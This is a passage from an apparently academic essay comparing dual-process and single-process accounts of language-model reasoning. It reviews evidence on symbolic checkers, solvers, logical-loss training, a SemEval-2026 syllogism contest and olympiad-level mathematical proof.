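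On the hardest HiToM questions, Qwen3-32B got 58 right both with and without reasoning, 49 only with reasoning and 39 only without it. With reasoning on, it therefore missed 39 of the 97 questions it got right without reasoning. Default-interventionists describe human deliberation as checking a quick answer and replacing it when it is wrong. If written reasoning worked mainly this way, it shouldn't lose 40% of the correct quick answers. Some of the 39 must have been lucky guesses, since the questions are multiple choice, but probably not most.

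### One process or two

Immediate answers differ greatly from answers with written reasoning, and in one respect the difference is qualitative. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, but a chain of thought can grow with the problem, so theorists can prove that writing out reasoning increases a model's computational power.

But a model that can take only a few steps in an immediate answer may still be reasoning within that limit, and the limit has risen. On the same two-hop questions, GPT-4's immediate answers were right about one time in ten, while Gemini 3 Pro's were right more than half the time. Leibo and colleagues predict this improvement for a single process that gets more practice, and it is hard to explain if immediate answers come from a system that can only associate. People also learn to do things automatically that once took effort, as chess players do, and dual-process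 theory has always allowed for this. But if defenders of the written-reasoning reading explain the improvement this way, "System 1" tells us nothing about which inferences an immediate answer can contain.

The amount of help also varies by degrees. Filler tokens add room for computation without adding steps, loops add a few steps without text, and written tokens add many steps, each of which adds to the input. o3's reasoning setting changes only how much it writes. None of these looks like the point at which a second system takes over. The single-process view needs one correction, because more computation does not always give better answers. Writing lowered the models' accuracy in the grammar task, and reasoning at length lowered it in some of the theory-of-mind tests, even after we allow for chains that were cut short.

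The best remaining evidence for two processes is that written reasoning changes the kind of error a model makes. It reduced belief bias in nearly every model that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested, as time to think does for people. Researchers could test the two accounts by stopping the chain of reasoning after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 tokens, making the model answer each time, and plotting belief bias against length. If there is only one process, the bias should fade gradually, and sooner for the kinds of syllogism most common in the model's training data. A sudden fall at about the same point in every chain, such as where the model first replaces the nouns in the premises with letters, would be much better evidence of a switch to a different way of reasoning.

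## Adding a symbolic reasoner

When a model writes out its reasoning, the same network performs every step. A developer can instead have a program that applies explicit rules do some of the steps. On the neural-versus-symbolic reading, this program is the System 2 that networks lack, so it should correct faults that remain after training.

### A program that checks each sentence

Nye and colleagues tested this idea in 2021 on bAbI, a set of simple artificial stories about people carrying things from room to room. Suppose Mary is at the office, and Daniel has just picked up an apple in the garden. The researchers' system continues the story as follows.

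1. GPT-3, with ten example stories in its prompt, proposes a sentence, such as "Mary dropped the apple there."
2. A second call to GPT-3 turns the sentence into a command, drop(Mary, apple).
3. A program of fewer than 200 lines, which they call a minimal world model, checks the command against its record of where everyone is and who is holding what. Daniel has the apple, so the program rejects the sentence.
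4. GPT-3 proposes another sentence, and the loop repeats until the program accepts one and updates its record.

Over 50 stories, the program rejected 53.1% of the sentences, and every story needed at least one replacement.

In a different setup, the system answered questions about a story, such as where the apple is. GPT-3 alone got 29.0% of 200 questions right. When it generated ten candidate answers and another neural network chose the most plausible one, the score rose only to 32.5%. When GPT-3 only translated the story and the question into commands, and the program worked out the answer, the score was 100%. GPT-3 could evidently understand each sentence but could not keep track of what the sentences implied together. The neural checker's low score is less informative, because nobody had trained the checker on stories of this kind.

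Nye and colleagues also tried family stories that people had written in ordinary English. A constraint solver called Z3 checked rules such as "nobody is both the parent and the uncle of the same person". Without the solver, 36.4% of generated stories were free of detected contradictions. With the solver and up to ten attempts per sentence, 93.5% were. Because the solver was also used to detect the contradictions in both cases, Nye and colleagues asked people which of two continuations made more sense. People preferred the sentence the solver had accepted to the one it had rejected 79% to 84% of the time. When a neural network did the checking instead, people preferred the sentence it chose 51% to 58% of the time, which is close to chance.

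### What a filter cannot add

The family stories needed only a sentence that broke no rules, and the network could usually produce one within ten attempts. Following instructions is harder because few answers are right. In the gSCAN test, a network reads a command such as "walk to the big square" and predicts a series of moves on a grid. Nye and colleagues had the network also predict the target's location. A program then carried out the moves and rejected any series that missed that location. The network could try up to 50 more times.

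| Test items | Network alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 57.2% | 74.7% |
| New comparisons of size | 41.0% | 53.6% |
| Known adverb with a new verb | 20.8% | 21.8% |
| Target in a direction absent from training | 0.0% | 0.01% |
| Adverb that appeared in one training example | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A filter can only choose among the answers the network proposes. If each proposal is right with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent proposals is right is $1-(1-p)^k$. With 50 proposals, that chance is 39% if $p$ = 1% and 0.05% if $p$ = 0.001%. Checking therefore helps much more when the network is sometimes right than when it almost never is.

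The check was also incomplete. It tested only whether the moves reached the predicted square, so it would accept a walk that ignored the word "cautiously". The network supplied the predicted square too, so the program would reject correct moves if that prediction was wrong.

The last three rows of the table report tests of systematic generalisation, which networks are said to lack, and the filter barely changed the results. A program that planned the route itself might have made more difference, as the program that worked out the answers to the bAbI questions did. But the programmer would have had to write down the meaning of every word. Nye and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits cases with a few important rules that someone can state by hand.

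### Repairing contradictions between stored facts

The bAbI facts are all in the prompt, but contradictions between facts in a model's weights are harder to repair because a program first has to query the model for its beliefs. Researchers often test such repairs on BeliefBank, which Nora Kassner and others published in 2021. It contains facts, such as "an albatross is a bird", and rules that connect them, such as "if it is a bird, it is an animal".

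ConCoRD, a 2022 system by Eric Mitchell and others, leaves the model unchanged and corrects its answers afterwards. One network answers a batch of questions, a second judges which answers imply or contradict each other, and a solver looks for the most compatible set. For example, if a model gives "ravens are birds" a probability of 0.9 and "ravens have wings" a probability of 0.4, it accepts the first statement and rejects the second. Given the rule that birds have wings, the solver can change the second answer to true.

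| Ravens are birds | Ravens have wings | Combined probability | Obeys the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | yes |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | no |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | yes |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | yes |

Answering each question separately, the model says that ravens are birds without wings. That is the most probable combination, but it breaks the rule. The best of the other three is "yes" to both, so the solver changes the second answer and corrects the mistake. (In ConCoRD the rules come from a neural network and may be wrong, so the solver treats a broken rule as a cost rather than forbidding it.)

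Now suppose the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1. "Yes" to both has a combined probability of 0.06, and "no" to both has 0.36. The solver therefore chooses "no" for both, which implies that ravens are not birds, and the model goes from one correct answer to none. Because the solver's only information about ravens is the model's confidence in each answer, this kind of repair improves accuracy only if the model is usually more confident in its true beliefs than in its false ones.

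Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, use the same rules during training instead. For a rule "if A, then B", their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\big(1 - P(A)\,(1 - P(B))\big)$$

With the first pair of probabilities, the rule holds with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46, and the loss is 0.78. Raising $P(B)$ to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.09. Lowering $P(A)$ to 0.1 instead would reduce it further, to 0.06, but would teach the model that ravens are not birds. Calanzone and colleagues avoid this by adding known facts. If A is known to be true, the only answers that satisfy the rule are "yes" to both A and B. The loss is then −log(0.9 × 0.4) = 1.02, and it can fall only if $P(A)$, $P(B)$ or both rise.

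The comparison used Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters. The training statements covered seven entities and the test statements covered 85. About 90% of the statements in BeliefBank are false, so the methods were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 for a model that calls every statement false.

| Method | F1 on the facts | Implications respected |
|---|---|---|
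| Unmodified model | 0.81 | 83% |
| ConCoRD (solver corrects the answers) | 0.91 | 91% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the facts | 0.03 | 72% |
| Logical loss, same facts plus the rules | 0.96 | 99% |

Ordinary fine-tuning failed because the model learned to answer "false" to nearly everything. The network trained on the rules did better than the one with a solver, and needed no solver to answer questions. But ordinary fine-tuning caught up when Calanzone and colleagues trained the model on 75% of a larger pool of facts that included the rules' conclusions. It then reached 0.97 and 98%, against 0.95 and 98% for the network trained on the rules. In this test, training on the rules made up for missing data.

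The model learned only the kinds of logic it was trained on. Llama 2 7B, trained on implications alone, was consistent on 98% of them but gave a statement and its negation the same answer 99% of the time. Training on both implication and negation raised its consistency on negation to 82% but lowered it on implication to 79%. It then averaged 0.80 across all measures of accuracy and consistency, compared with 0.55 for Llama 2 70B, which is ten times larger, without this training. It also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, as its perplexity rose from 52.3 to 62.2.

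Neither method guarantees overall consistency. A solver can make the answers in one batch agree, but it may settle the same question differently in another. Training affects every answer the model gives but doesn't rule out contradictions.

### A contest on validity

A solver should help most clearly with belief bias, because a program that receives only "all A are B" has no information about whether the conclusion is believable. SemEval, a yearly series of shared tests in language processing, ran a contest on this problem in 2026. Each system had to judge whether a syllogism was valid, whatever its content. One example is invalid but has a believable conclusion: not all canines are fish, no fish are mammals, so every canine is a mammal. The organisers supplied 960 English syllogisms for training, and the main test had 191. Other tracks added irrelevant premises or 11 more languages.

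The ranking combined accuracy with the content effect (CE), which here averages several gaps in accuracy between valid and invalid, and believable and unbelievable, arguments:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \ln(1 + CE)}$$

A system with 95.29% accuracy scores 95.29 if it has no content effect, but only 39.1 if its content effect is 3.21 points. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, showed that this sensitivity to small content effects makes the ranking unreliable. Each of the four groups had only about 48 test items, so even an unbiased system with 98% accuracy would show a content effect of about 2.3 points by chance, which more than halves its score. They found that only four main-track entries had a content effect that chance could not easily explain. Accuracy is therefore the better basis for comparing entries.

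Hybrid entries used a language model to translate each argument into formal notation and a program to judge its validity. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used Google's Gemini 3 Flash for the translation. The program could be very simple. A syllogism has three sentences, each of one of four types ("all", "no", "some", "some … not"), and the term its premises share can be placed in four ways, which gives 4³ × 4 = 256 forms. Only 24 of these are valid. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, looked up each argument in a table of the 24 and got a perfect score.

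Other entries used no program to judge the arguments. In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small network, mDeBERTa, on 23,524 syllogisms. A rule-based generator produced most of them, covering all 256 forms and replacing the nouns in some with gibberish. In *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on arguments with abstract placeholders instead of real things.

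| System (main English track) | Program judges validity? | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | no | 98.43% | 2.13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with a rule-based program | yes | 100% | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B with a theorem prover (Kartáč) | yes | 95.29% | 3.21 |
| mDeBERTa trained on generated syllogisms | no | 100% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained with placeholders | no | 96.34% | 2.15 |
| Unnamed commercial model (Li) | no | 99.48% | 1.06 |

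The best neural entry matched the best hybrids, and a plain mDeBERTa trained on the same generated data without the extra loss terms also got everything right. This is direct evidence against the claim that networks cannot separate form from content, but only within a closed set of 256 forms. A network could have learned something like Fu's table, and the contest didn't test longer arguments. The neural result also depended on rules, because a symbolic program generated the training data.

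Training a network on logical forms does not always work so well. In *AbstractReasoner at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Chowdhury, Pavlovich and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on written reasoning and symbolic abstractions, and it scored 31.16 on held-out items. In *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), small models trained on a mixture of English and logical notation scored 27.80.

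A solver adds much more to a weak model than to a strong one. On their validation items, Kartáč and colleagues found that Qwen3 4B judged 84.17% of arguments correctly by itself and 95.83% when it only translated them for a theorem prover. When they gave the model its own correct-looking formulas and asked it to do the deduction, it got 79.22%, so it was better at translating than at deducing. Gemini 3 Flash gained only 1.6 points from its program. The two models were tested on different items, but Gemini already got 98% right, so it could not have gained as much as Qwen did.

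The hybrids' weak point was translating arguments into logic. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) used language models to extract each argument's structure and Z3 to check its validity. Z3 applies logic perfectly, but the combination was right only 74.7% of the time. It recognised 97.6% of invalid arguments but only 52.2% of valid ones, because misreading one premise usually makes a valid argument invalid, while a misread invalid argument usually stays invalid. For example, "There are no humans that are not made of glass" means that all humans are made of glass, but the system read it as saying that none are.

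Akinfaderin and Diallo therefore used Z3 only to settle close votes. Five combinations of model and prompt voted on each of 960 arguments, and Z3 decided the 76 that split three to two. It overturned the majority in 30 of those cases, 19 times correctly and 11 times wrongly, which raised accuracy from 93.4% to 94.3%. This net gain of eight arguments is weak evidence, although most of it came from invalid arguments with believable conclusions, where belief bias does the most harm.

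Some of the remaining errors were not errors of logic. Kartáč and colleagues traced 10 of their 21 mistakes on validation items to wrong labels in the data. Others depended on how to read a sentence, which no solver can settle. For example, the team took "It is not true that any flower is a plant" to mean that some flowers are not plants, but the official answer was based on reading it to mean that none are.

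On the hardest track, with 12 languages and irrelevant premises, hybrids had a small advantage at most. Muhamad and colleagues' system classified 90.63% of arguments correctly, compared with 89.06% for Shaikh and colleagues' network and 86.98% for Gemini 3 Flash alone.

### Contradictory premises

A solver can derive any conclusion from premises that contradict each other. Akinfaderin and Diallo therefore had Z3 check the premises for consistency first, and left the decision to the language models if the check failed.

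*Conflict-Aware Fusion* (Bao, Fu and Witbrock, 2025) taught a network to do a similar check without a solver. Bao and colleagues first trained three small models (BERT, Qwen2-1.5B and TinyLlama) to answer questions from lists of facts and rules. All three answered every ordinary question correctly, but they scored 0% when the list included an added fact that contradicted the others, because they kept deducing as if the contradiction were not there.

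To fix this, Bao and colleagues trained a model to begin every answer by checking the facts and to stop if it found a conflict. They used 11,200 examples, then a second stage of training that rewarded the model for stopping when it should. The resulting model got 100% on both the ordinary and the contradictory items. When they deleted a rule that the conclusion needed, it got 73.5%, compared with about 25% for the models without this training.

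The order of the steps seems to matter. Adding varied examples without the written check gave 97.2% on contradictions but only 52.5% on ordinary items, which suggests the model had learned to stop too readily. Bao and colleagues call their check System 2 and the deduction after it System 1, which reverses the usual assignment of logic to System 2.

However, the results are narrow because all the items came from one template, with 20 groups of test problems. The 0% scores also look worse than they are, since ordinary training never taught the models to stop at a contradiction. Stopping is a sensible convention, but a network has to be trained to follow it, just as Akinfaderin and Diallo had to program it for Z3.

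### Mathematical proof

Syllogisms have a short, fixed list of forms, so a program can look up the answers in a table and a language model can memorise them. Mathematical proof is a much harder test, because each problem needs a new chain of deductions and one wrong step can invalidate the proof.

Belle and Marcus use mathematics as a leading example of what hybrids can do. AlphaGeometry, from Google DeepMind, combines a language model with a symbolic deduction engine. The engine deduces everything it can from a diagram, and if that doesn't solve the problem, the language model suggests an extra point or line. DeepMind compared the two parts to "thinking, fast and slow". In AlphaProof, a language model proposes steps in Lean, which accepts only those that follow from what came before. In 2024, AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems at the International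 Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took days to solve some of them.

These systems work much like Nye's story generator, in which a network proposes and a program accepts or rejects. Filtering alone doesn't improve the network, but AlphaProof also learns from the proofs that Lean accepts, so good proposals become more likely.

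Hybrids are also attractive because a symbolic reasoner can guarantee that answers follow a rule. A network outputs probabilities, so it may give some probability to an answer that breaks a rule, however well it has learned the rule. Belle and Marcus add that networks need large amounts of data, do badly on data unlike their training data, and cannot easily absorb knowledge that an expert could write down. The bAbI results illustrate the last point, since 200 lines of code did what GPT-3 could not.

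The strongest evidence against the need for a symbolic reasoner began to appear in 2025. That July, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a general language model, writing out its reasoning, had solved five of the six olympiad problems. That score earns a gold medal. The hybrid systems had reached silver level the year before. The new models read the official problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical English within the contestants' time limit. They found the solutions without a proof checker, and human mathematicians graded the proofs.

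Research results followed in 2026, including the 3-SAT proof that Claude found and Anthropic formalised. Claude supplied the argument, and the proof checker verified that it had no gaps. In AlphaGeometry, by contrast, the deduction engine derives most of a proof itself. Using Lean to check a finished proof does not mean that a mathematician or a network needs Lean to reason.

Belle and Marcus could first reply that the companies do not publish their training methods, which may well use Lean, code or other symbolic tools to grade the network's attempts. If so, part of the credit belongs to a symbolic program, as it does to the program that generated Shaikh's training data. But their claim would then be about how a network learns to reason, and no longer that a network needs a solver when it reasons.

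They also use "neuro-symbolic" very broadly, to include networks that call a calculator, networks trained with logical losses like Calanzone's, and even AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, because its design reflects knowledge of geometry. Almost any successful system could qualify under this definition, so it is hard to see what result could count against the approach. Their narrower claim, that a solver separate from the language model is unavoidable, can be tested, and the olympiad proofs of 2025 are strong evidence against it.

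A stronger reply is about reliability. A proof in English can contain an error that both its author and its readers miss, and a network can produce such proofs faster than people can check them. Lean removes that problem for any argument that someone has formalised correctly, though FregeLogic's misread premises show that formalisation can go wrong. For someone who wants assurance, a checker is still valuable when the network is usually right, perhaps even more so, because readers are least likely to notice rare errors.
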